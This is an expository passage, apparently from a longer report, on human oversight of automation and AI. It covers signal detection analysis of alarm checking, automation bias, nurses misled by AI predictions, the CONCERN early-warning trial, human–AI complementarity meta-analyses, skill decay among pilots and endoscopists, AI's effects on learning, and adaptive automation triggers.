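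The model comes from signal detection theory, which describes a decision maker by two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell true flags from false ones. The response criterion is how much evidence she requires before she accepts a flag. A sensible criterion depends on how common faults are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Researchers usually calculate sensitivity, written d′, as

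d′ = z(share of true flags accepted) − z(share of false flags accepted)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. An operator who accepts true and false flags equally often has a d′ of zero.

Suppose a plant has 10,000 cases, 200 of them (2 per cent) faults. The machine flags 90 per cent of the faults and 10 per cent of the normal cases, giving 180 true flags and 980 false ones. Only about 15.5 per cent of its flags are true, because normal cases outnumber faults 49 to 1. The table shows the results of five ways of handling the flags.

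| What the operator accepts | Faults detected | False alarms | Accepted flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 180 (90%) | 980 (10%) | 15.5% |
| 95% of true flags, 40% of false ones | 171 (85.5%) | 392 (4%) | 30% |
| 60% of true flags, 5% of false ones | 108 (54%) | 49 (0.5%) | 69% |
| Half of all flags, at random | 90 (45%) | 490 (5%) | 15.5% |
| No flags | 0 | 0 | None accepted |

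An operator who accepts every flag gets the same results as the machine alone, which is right in about 90 per cent of cases. The machine with the operator in the second row is right in about 96 per cent. An operator who rejects every flag finds no faults but is right in about 98 per cent of cases, and so would rank above both on overall accuracy.

The operator in the second row removes 588 false alarms but misses nine faults that the machine had flagged. If her time is not counted, her filtering is better than accepting every flag unless a missed fault does more harm than about 65 false alarms. It is better than rejecting every flag as long as a missed fault does more harm than about 2.3 false alarms.

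The operators in the second and third rows have the same sensitivity, a d′ of about 1.9, and differ only in their criterion, which is how much evidence they require before accepting a flag. The operator in the third row requires much more, so she rarely accepts a false flag but rejects 72 true ones. The operator who accepts flags at random has no sensitivity. She makes the system worse than the machine alone because she rejects half the detected faults, and the flags she accepts are no more trustworthy than before.

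None of these operators finds the 20 faults that the machine didn't flag, because in this model they examine only flagged cases. To find those 20, they would have to monitor the process themselves, which would leave less time for checking flags.

Woods reports that even a sensitive machine's output rapidly loses value as evidence when its criterion is biased towards or against reporting a fault. If a cautious designer set the machine in the example to catch 99 per cent of faults, with its sensitivity unchanged, it would also flag about 41 per cent of normal cases. The operator would have more than three times as many flags to check, and fewer than one in twenty would indicate a real fault.

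### Accepting too much

The example holds the operator's sensitivity and criterion fixed, but people change how they work as they get used to a machine. They may become complacent and monitor it too little. Automation bias is the related tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when the operator does nothing because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when she follows wrong advice although other information contradicts it. In the example, she would make an error of omission if she missed one of the 20 unflagged faults because no flag had appeared, and an error of commission if she accepted a false flag that the gauges contradicted.

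Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias in 2010. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with monitoring for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it. Some people followed wrong advice even after looking at information that contradicted it, apparently without taking that information in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

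It is easier to allege complacency after an accident than to establish it. An operator with several displays to watch should look less often at the most reliable one, and will then occasionally miss a failure, so one missed failure is little evidence of complacency. An investigator has to show that the operator looked less often than was reasonable, given how often the machine failed and what else the operator had to do.

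Operators can become less vigilant when a machine's advice is better. The Harvard Digital Data Design Institute describes research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua on recruiters who assessed job applications with AI help. Recruiters with a visibly flawed system stayed vigilant, spent more time on each application and learned where the system was weak, while those with a better one worked faster and delegated more. Dell'Acqua does not recommend installing worse systems. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the researcher Moehring similarly says it isn't obvious that the best-performing model will be the best one for people to work with.

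### Rejecting too much

Operators can also neglect or underuse automation, which Parasuraman and Victor Riley called disuse in 1997. They named false alarms as a common cause. When 15.5 per cent of flags are true, an operator who dismisses a flag without looking will be right more than four times out of five. She won't learn from experience that the habit is dangerous until a true flag comes along.

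*Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that interrupt nurses over patients who are clearly not at risk, until the nurses grow tired of them. Organisations can also respond to nuisance alerts by limiting a warning system for everyone who uses it. When a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam in August 1997, a ground system that warns controllers about low-flying aircraft gave no useful warning, because the Federal Aviation Administration had restricted it to reduce nuisance alerts. American investigators listed that decision among the contributing causes.

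People override correct advice even without a history of false alarms. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system alone 73 per cent, and people who saw its predictions 69 per cent. Because there were only two possible answers, people who saw the predictions could do worse than the AI system only by overriding more correct predictions than wrong ones.

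In an experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI system, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the system's predictions. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. In signal detection terms, they have greater sensitivity. Telling the participants who judged hotel reviews to trust the AI system more would have changed only their criterion. Their scores would have risen, but if they had accepted every prediction, they would only have matched the system's own 73 per cent.

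Correct advice is hardest to recognise when it departs from normal practice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which describes a simulation study of sepsis treatment, points out that developers want clinical AI systems to improve on current care. A system that succeeds will sometimes recommend doses clinicians would not have chosen, and may give no reason. Clinicians then have to tell harmful recommendations from ones that are better than their own judgement, when both look wrong to an experienced doctor.

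### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods tested such judgements with 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. They published the study in 2025 and explained it that year in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, an article for the website AI Frontiers. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. Higher concern for emergencies and lower concern for other patients counted as better performance.

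According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants always saw a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared that display alone with three forms of AI help:

- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- annotations that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition;
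- the percentage and the annotations together.

Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. The researchers measured these changes against how well participants separated emergencies from other cases without AI, so a loss can exceed 100 per cent. For example, if participants had rated emergencies three points higher on average without AI, a loss of 100 per cent would remove that gap, and a loss of 120 per cent would leave emergencies rated 0.6 points lower than other cases.

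Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the indicator, a solid red bar, overrode everything else. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, doing less harm when the algorithm was wrong and less good when it was right.

The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants handled easily without it, so in principle the two had complementary strengths. But participants misjudged those same cases when they were shown the algorithm's misleading predictions. Follow-up analyses indicated that they did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. Morey and his colleagues think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They do not think that participants had stopped trying or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

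The result complicates the 1985 proposal. A percentage is formally evidence, and participants had the raw data beside it and full authority to disagree, yet they treated it like a verdict. Calling a machine's output evidence is apparently not enough to make people weigh it. The annotations were closer to what Woods had recommended, but misleading ones also swayed participants in the wrong direction.

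Nearly all the study's participants were students, and they assessed records rather than patients in a ward, with no colleagues to ask. The researchers chose cases to cover good, mediocre and poor AI performance, so the figures do not estimate how often such a tool would cause harm in a hospital. They do show that an average can hide poor results on some cases. If an algorithm misleads on one case in twenty, the gains on the other nineteen could easily make the average favourable. Morey and his colleagues therefore recommend testing people and AI together, and reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails.

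### A warning system built on nurses' records

A much larger hospital trial had a favourable result. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested a machine-learning system that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. The paper's final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025.

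CONCERN is a warning system that uses the way nurses keep records, whereas most such systems rely on vital signs and laboratory results. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often, take more measurements and write more comments. Casey (2025) reports in *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* that one revealing sign was simply that a measurement had been taken at an unusual time, such as a white blood cell count at two in the morning. Colleagues rarely read these entries. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that a nurse could circle a worrying value in red on a paper chart, but electronic records had no equally visible substitute. CONCERN shows the pattern to the whole care team as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, updated every hour.

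The researchers randomly assigned 37 hospital units to use CONCERN and 37 to carry on as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death was 35.6 per cent lower in the units with CONCERN. NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55 per cent in those units and 0.95 per cent in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. With CONCERN, average stays were about 15 hours shorter, the risk of sepsis was 7.5 per cent lower, and unexpected transfers to intensive care were 24.9 per cent more likely. Rossetti and her colleagues see the extra transfers as a sign that staff acted earlier. They found no significant difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions.

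The 2024 analysis counted a death only if it was the first adverse event of the stay, so it left out patients who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there. Because CONCERN increased those transfers, some of the difference in deaths may reflect which event came first rather than fewer patients dying.

The results of the trial and the student experiment are compatible. In the experiment, the algorithm and the participant judged the same patient, so the algorithm's output could conflict with what the participant would have concluded alone. CONCERN passes a nurse's judgement on to doctors who might not have known about it. Its score is less likely to conflict with the nurse's view because it is partly based on her worry. The display does not seem to explain the different results, because a red icon is as blunt a signal as a red bar.

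The researchers also measured different things. Rossetti's group compared patient outcomes over a year with and without the system. They did not report how staff responded when a score was wrong, which Morey's group set out to test. Staff may have followed some misleading green icons while the system still did more good than harm overall.

Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that CONCERN would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of the nurses it advises. If nurses came to rely on the green icon and checked patients marked green less often, the system would have less information to work with. Hospitals therefore have a practical reason to protect nurses' vigilance, as mutual preservation requires. But the trial did not test whether vigilance declined.

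### When the pair beats the better partner

Units with CONCERN did better than units without it, but that comparison does not show whether people and machine together did better than either could alone, which was the standard Woods set in 1985. Researchers now call this standard complementarity or synergy. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is that the team's error must be strictly lower than either partner's error alone. An easier test, called augmentation, requires the team to beat only the person alone. It is the relevant test where law or safety rules out full automation.

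The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and her colleagues covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Human–AI combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better partner by 0.23. They beat the better partner by 0.46 when that was the person, and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so the results largely reflect how well people judged the AI's advice. Neither explanations nor confidence ratings made a significant difference.

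Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative systems, almost none of them in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, the same pattern the earlier review found with much less capable technology.

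The newer shortfall is based on only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Leaving out the outliers reduces it to 0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. These are reasons to distrust the exact figure, but the agreement with the earlier review makes the direction of the effect more credible.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to establish an effect. The newer association offers some support for dividing the work, which would spare the operator from judging complete answers. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, which they were not in the 2024 review. But Vaccaro and her colleagues call these comparisons exploratory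 and did not correct for how many they made, so researchers still need to test both findings in experiments that vary one feature at a time.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that a rule for combining two partners' judgements according to their confidence can beat the better partner only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. If a doctor and an algorithm each get 80 of 100 cases right but fail on the same 20, choosing between their answers cannot correct any of those errors. If they fail on different cases, at least one of them is always right, so the team can improve by working out which to believe when they disagree. The threshold falls as the number of possible answers grows, and with five options it is about half as high as with two. The paper's predictions closely matched team accuracy on two image-classification datasets.

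This may help explain the nurses' results. When they worked separately from the algorithm, their errors were partly different from its errors. Once they had seen its prediction, they tended to make its mistakes as well, and the difference that could have helped them disappeared. If this explanation is right, asking operators to record their own judgement before they see the machine's might preserve that difference, though it would also duplicate work, as Woods noted. The theorem covers only the combining of finished judgements, not discussions in which partners arrive at a new answer.

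Some pairs do outperform both partners. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on how much stock to order. A conventional optimisation program made a recommendation, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. Averaged over three versions of the task, these teams scored 0.534, about 10 per cent more than the 0.484 scored by the better of two alternatives, the program with a person or the program with the language model. The person still judged a machine's finished proposal, so the kind of arrangement Woods criticised can work, at least in a task like this one.

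Nearly all of this research measures performance at one point in time. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, argue that researchers should follow a person and an AI over a series of decisions. Their example is a programmer who trusts an AI assistant, grows cautious after some errors, and relaxes again when it seems reliable. An assistant that admits uncertainty may please her less today but lead to better work later, because she keeps checking. Their argument is based on a workshop, and they report no test of it. The 2026 meta-analysis cannot test it either, since its estimates do not establish what happens to people's learning or existing skills.

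## How skills fade when a machine does the work

To find out whether a doctor could still work alone after a year of using an AI system, researchers have to follow people over time or compare those who have practised a skill recently with those who have not. A few researchers have done this with pilots and doctors, and others have run short trials of how people learn a new skill with AI help.

### Decay, failure to acquire and loss of confidence

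An operator may depend on a machine for several reasons. A captain who navigated by radio beacons for ten years may have forgotten how after fifteen more with a moving map, which is decay. A young first officer who has always had the map may never have learned, which is failure to acquire. Another pilot may still be able to fly a good approach by hand but leave the autopilot on, because he doubts himself or expects awkward questions from the airline if he drifts off the ideal path. He has lost confidence or willingness, and will probably lose the skill too if he stops using it.

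A captain whose manual flying skills have faded needs a refresher, but a first officer who never fully learned those skills needs the full course. A pilot who leaves the autopilot on needs an employer who lets him practise flying by hand.

All these losses develop over weeks or years, whereas an operator can lose track of a process in minutes. An operator who has lost track may recover by studying the displays for another minute, but nobody can relearn a skill in the few seconds that a takeover sometimes allows.

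A pilot taking over from automation needs both awareness and skill. The crew of Air France flight 447 never recognised that their aircraft had stalled, so skill in stall recovery could not help them. A pilot who recognises a stall but has not practised the recovery for years may lower the nose too little or too late. Slides from NASA list lost awareness and atrophied skills as separate reasons for accidents, and give the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 as a case of lost awareness. The two overlap, however, because working out what an aircraft is doing is itself a skill that can decay.

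### Hand-flying and the thinking that goes with it

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps and picturing where the aircraft was.

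In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, spent about five hours in a full simulator. An experienced 747 pilot sat beside each one and carried out routine requests but offered no advice.

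The researchers tested hand-flying by removing the automation in stages. Pilots flew first with the autopilot, then by hand with guidance from the flight director, a display that calculates the necessary control inputs. Finally, they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. To test navigation, the researchers took away the flight management computer and its map, so pilots had to use radio beacons and paper charts. They also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that normally alerts pilots to them.

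The table gives some of the results without the automation. The researchers counted only errors that mattered in operation, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude or 10 knots from an assigned speed.

| Task | Attempts with an error |
|---|---|
| Holding course by hand during arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Holding altitude by hand during arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Holding speed by hand during arrival | 7 of 48 |
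| Setting the final approach course printed on the chart | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |

The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During arrival, the differences between flying by hand and flying on autopilot were not statistically significant. Partial automation sometimes made flying harder. In the climb after an abandoned approach, pilots missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic thrust on, but in only 2 of 32 when they did everything themselves.

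Only one pilot navigated all three phases without a recorded error. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". When an instrument failed, nearly every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but many did not then compare it with the other instruments. All five who failed to cross-check the faulty altimeter left their assigned altitude. In the hardest test, blocked probes made every airspeed reading wrong, and 15 of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning. Half of them set it off at least four times.

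About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates lose the mental skills they would need without it. That is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots and found a correlation, so some of them may simply have been less attentive people.

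The study has a larger weakness as evidence of decay, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores for comparison. They inferred forgetting from the pilots' reports of their training. This is reasonable for navigation, since all 16 pilots remembered considerable training with radio beacons. But three did not report considerable training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings, so some of the trouble with faults may have involved skills the pilots never learned.

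### Later evidence from airline pilots

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand using only the basic instruments. Practice was a better predictor of their precision than total experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots make few flights, and therefore few landings, each month, so the researchers recommend giving them extra training or more frequent short-haul work.

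The title of Haslbeck and Hörmann's paper states that automation "erodes" fine motor skill, which seems to contradict Casner's finding. The studies probably disagree because they measured skill differently. A pilot can fly less smoothly than he used to and still stay within 300 feet of his altitude, and Casner and colleagues described their pilots' hand-flying as somewhat rusty. Haslbeck and Hörmann's much larger sample is better evidence on that point. However, they too compared different pilots instead of following the same ones over time, and the pilots who rarely practice tend to fly long-haul, which may affect performance in other ways.

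Pilots may not notice their skills fading. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but performed every manoeuvre below the standard for an American airline transport licence. Airlines therefore cannot rely on pilots to ask for practice when they need it.

### Polyp detection before and after AI

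The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen, and in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials they raised the rate by about eight percentage points.

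Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI after they had been exposed to it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off at random according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

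Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and detection fell at all four centres.

Choosing the AI days at random makes the second period's examinations with and without AI fairly comparable, but it does not make the two periods comparable with each other. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, when about half used AI. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but Budzyń and colleagues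 had no record of inspection times.

With AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, also below the old rate without AI, though not significantly so after adjustment. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, with the AI making up for only part of the loss. Or something about the patients or the workload may have lowered detection in every examination, with or without AI.

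Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors probably didn't lose skill through lack of practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change within a few months for reasons unrelated to AI, but for the same reason they are unlikely to have forgotten how to spot polyps. They were also still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. The researchers suggest that doctors may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without AI. That is closer to a loss of willingness than of skill, and more unaided practice might not help much.

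However, a journal comment on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's results a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with AI. Budzyń and colleagues themselves call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both with and without AI.

### Learning with AI help

Randomised trials give firmer evidence on failure to acquire skills, because researchers can teach people something new and test them the same day. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the trial, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. They had 35 minutes to build two features. Only one of the two groups had an AI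 assistant, which could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The developers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers with AI finished the task about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

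Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the developers who had AI by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
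| Left all the code to it | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The developers who asked only about concepts learned about as much as the average developer without AI and worked slightly faster. Those who had the assistant fix their errors were the slowest and learned the least. But the groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working. Better programmers may have preferred to ask about concepts, so the table is a source of ideas for future trials, not evidence that one method causes better learning. The developers also took the quiz straight after the task, so nobody knows how the two groups would have compared a month later.

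A larger trial in school mathematics found similar harm, which the students' practice scores did not reveal. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent among about a thousand secondary school students. On a later exam without AI, those students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had the tutor.

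*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. People asked for more help when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The worse performance is weaker evidence than the mathematics trial, because people who find puzzles difficult presumably ask for help more often.

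Employers face the same difficulty as the mathematics teacher, because a programmer who uses AI instead of practising can turn out the same work as one who uses it alongside practice (Yao, 2026, *When the Scaffold Stays On*). Yao followed 10,419 users of an online programming contest site and linked them to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds let through the people who had kept practising. The study is observational, but it supports testing people without AI if an employer needs to know what they can do unaided.

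### Skills that may deserve to fade

Few engineers regret losing their skill with a slide rule, and practicing an obsolete skill takes time away from useful ones. The pilots in Casner's study had trouble without the flight computer, but an airline could reasonably question paying for practice in a navigation method that none of them uses. Anthropic makes a similar concession about programming, where it expects remembering the exact form of commands to matter less than designing whole systems.

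The argument works only if nobody will need the skill again, whether to take over from the machine or to check it. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the American aviation regulator, states that pilots must be proficient enough to fly manually at any time, even for an entire flight. An airline that expects this of its pilots cannot treat hand-flying as dispensable. It would first need an aircraft that can cope with failures without the pilot.

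The need to check a machine is easier to overlook. Suppose a hospital leaves its polyp detector on for every colonoscopy and decides that unaided detection no longer matters. The detector will miss some polyps. If the hospital counts on the doctor to find those, she still needs to be able to spot polyps unaided. If her job is only to steer the camera and remove what the detector marks, the hospital can let that skill fade, but it should not then describe her as a safeguard against the detector's mistakes.

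It is also hard to discard one skill without affecting another. A software company might want engineers who can find errors but don't need to write code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers without AI made more errors while coding, and the researchers suspect that these developers learned to find errors by fixing their own. If so, the company would have to teach that skill another way.

Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the radio beacon correctly and flew to it. The more serious navigation errors came later, when pilots did not look at the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Pilots also need to do this to check a flight computer, so an airline could let them forget how to tune a beacon but would still need them to know how to follow a flight.

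### Keeping skills in use

Regulators favour manual practice on ordinary flights as well as in training. The FAA recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, with various combinations of automation switched off. The captain should decide when conditions are suitable. European policies range from encouraging pilots to disconnect the automation below a certain altitude to requiring them to keep it on except during take-off and landing. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European regulator, also encourages practice but advises a more careful assessment of when it is safe. Neither the FAA's recommendation nor EASA's bulletin is binding.

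The evidence for such practice is reasonable but indirect. Haslbeck and Hörmann's result suggests that recent practice helps, but it doesn't establish how much an airline should schedule. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. A quota might also reward the wrong kind of practice. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but this probably does too little to maintain instrument scanning skills, because the flight director already calculates the control inputs needed.

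Many pilots have limited freedom to practise flying by hand. In a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, reported in AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*, only 36 per cent of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over 20 airlines. Some commented that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear the airline's flight-data monitoring will flag their deviations, and that less experienced pilots practise least. The survey was small, but these comments describe how pilots who become less willing to fly by hand could lose the skill. EASA wants airlines to use the same flight data to monitor the effects of manual flying. This is sensible for safety, but it could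 discourage the practice EASA recommends unless pilots trust that the airline will not hold small deviations against them.

Simulators let pilots practise failures that would be too dangerous in flight. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that even computer-based simulators might maintain the mental skills, which seem to need practice most. But it matters what pilots practise. Those who reported practising puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better with the faults in the experiment, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones. The FAA also warns that well-known, repeated exercises may not show a pilot's real ability, and recommends unexpected scenarios. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the airline survey, argues that simulators build basic skills but not the confidence that comes from real flights. This is an experienced trainer's opinion, not a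 measured result, but if he is right, simulator sessions would help more with skill decay than with lost confidence.

Casner and colleagues also consider asking pilots to monitor more actively, for example by making their own rough calculation before accepting the computer's, but they doubt whether people can stay attentive to automation that seldom fails.

Asking an operator for her judgement before she sees the machine's might keep her skill in use and her errors different from the machine's. A polyp detector, for example, might wait until the doctor has inspected a stretch of bowel before marking anything. Budzyń and colleagues mention such "cognitive forcing" techniques as a topic for future studies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reviews the nearest supporting evidence, a trial in which 968 participants practised responding to people with empathy and an AI assessed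 their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large gain. These participants did the work themselves and the AI commented on it, whereas the students with the mathematics tutor could get help with the work itself.

That trial concerned people learning a skill, so it does not show that the same arrangement would preserve an expert's existing skill. A hospital could limit the duplicated work by asking for the doctor's judgement first in only a sample of examinations. This would also give it a regular measure of her unaided skill.

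## How adaptive automation decides when to take over and hand back

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes adaptive automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as poor performance or high workload. This differs from a fixed schedule, such as a hospital asking for the doctor's unaided judgement in every tenth examination. The American engineer William Rouse proposed adaptive automation in the 1970s, and by the early 1990s the US Navy and NASA were funding experiments on it.

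An amount of automation that suits a busy hour may leave the operator with almost nothing to do in a quiet one, and she may then lose track of the process. Adaptive automation might avoid both this and overload by doing more in busy hours and less in quiet ones.

### Monitor, estimate, adapt

An adaptive system works in a loop. It monitors the operator and the task, estimates the operator's state from those measurements, and changes the machine's share of the work. That change affects the operator, which alters the next measurements.

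On a quiet morning, an air traffic controller who has conflict-detection software looks for conflicts herself. As traffic builds up, the system records that she is handling eighteen aircraft instead of eight and taking six seconds to answer a pilot's call instead of two. It estimates that her workload is too high and gives conflict detection to the software. An hour later the traffic has thinned and she is answering promptly, so the system gives detection back to her.

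Estimating the operator's workload is the weakest step. A controller who takes six seconds to reply may be overloaded, bored and no longer listening, or on the telephone to the next sector. An overloaded controller needs more automation, a bored one probably needs less, and one on the telephone needs no change. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping the operator within a band of "proper" workload, because too little work can be as disastrous as too much. A system with that goal has to detect whether the operator is above or below the band, but poor performance can occur in either case.

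Experimenters have used poor performance to justify opposite changes. In a 1996 experiment, participants who missed too many faults got a task back from the machine, while in a 2009 experiment, the machine took over a task from participants who missed too many changes on a map. Both rules made sense because the experimenters had set up the work and knew whether people were likely to be doing too little or too much. A system in a working cockpit would have to determine this itself.

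### Five kinds of trigger

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists five kinds of trigger for a change in automation: critical events, measured performance, physiological signals, models of the operator, and combinations of these.

A critical event is an outside event that the designer has specified in advance. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of papers from the US Navy's research, gives the example of a hostile aircraft suddenly appearing, after which the machine starts certain defensive measures by itself. This is probably the easiest trigger to build, but it works only for events the designer has foreseen. It also takes no account of the pilot, who may be coping well.

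With a performance trigger, the system scores the operator's work and acts when the score crosses a limit. For example, it might take over identifying targets if the operator has noticed fewer than half of the recent changes on her map. This trigger responds to the individual, but only after her performance has suffered, and it needs a task that produces enough events to score.

Physiological signals include heart rate, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), describes a system, tested in simulated air traffic control, that estimated mental workload from brain activity and switched on automation when the estimate was high. Such signals are available continuously, even when the operator is doing nothing that could be scored, but it is harder to establish whether they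 measure the right thing.

A model can predict when the operator will need a change without measuring her during the work. One kind assumes that two tasks interfere when they draw on the same mental resources, and would trigger automation whenever, for example, a pilot had to read two displays at once. A simpler model might predict that anyone who has watched an automatic system for 40 minutes is no longer monitoring it well. Neither model accounts for whether a particular pilot is having an unusually good or bad day.

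Hybrids combine these methods to offset their individual weaknesses. Morrison's collection describes one proposal in which engineers would train the system beforehand on measurements of people's performance and workload, and critical events would trigger the changes in actual flight. The pilot would not have to wear sensors, but the system would still reflect how people had coped with similar events.

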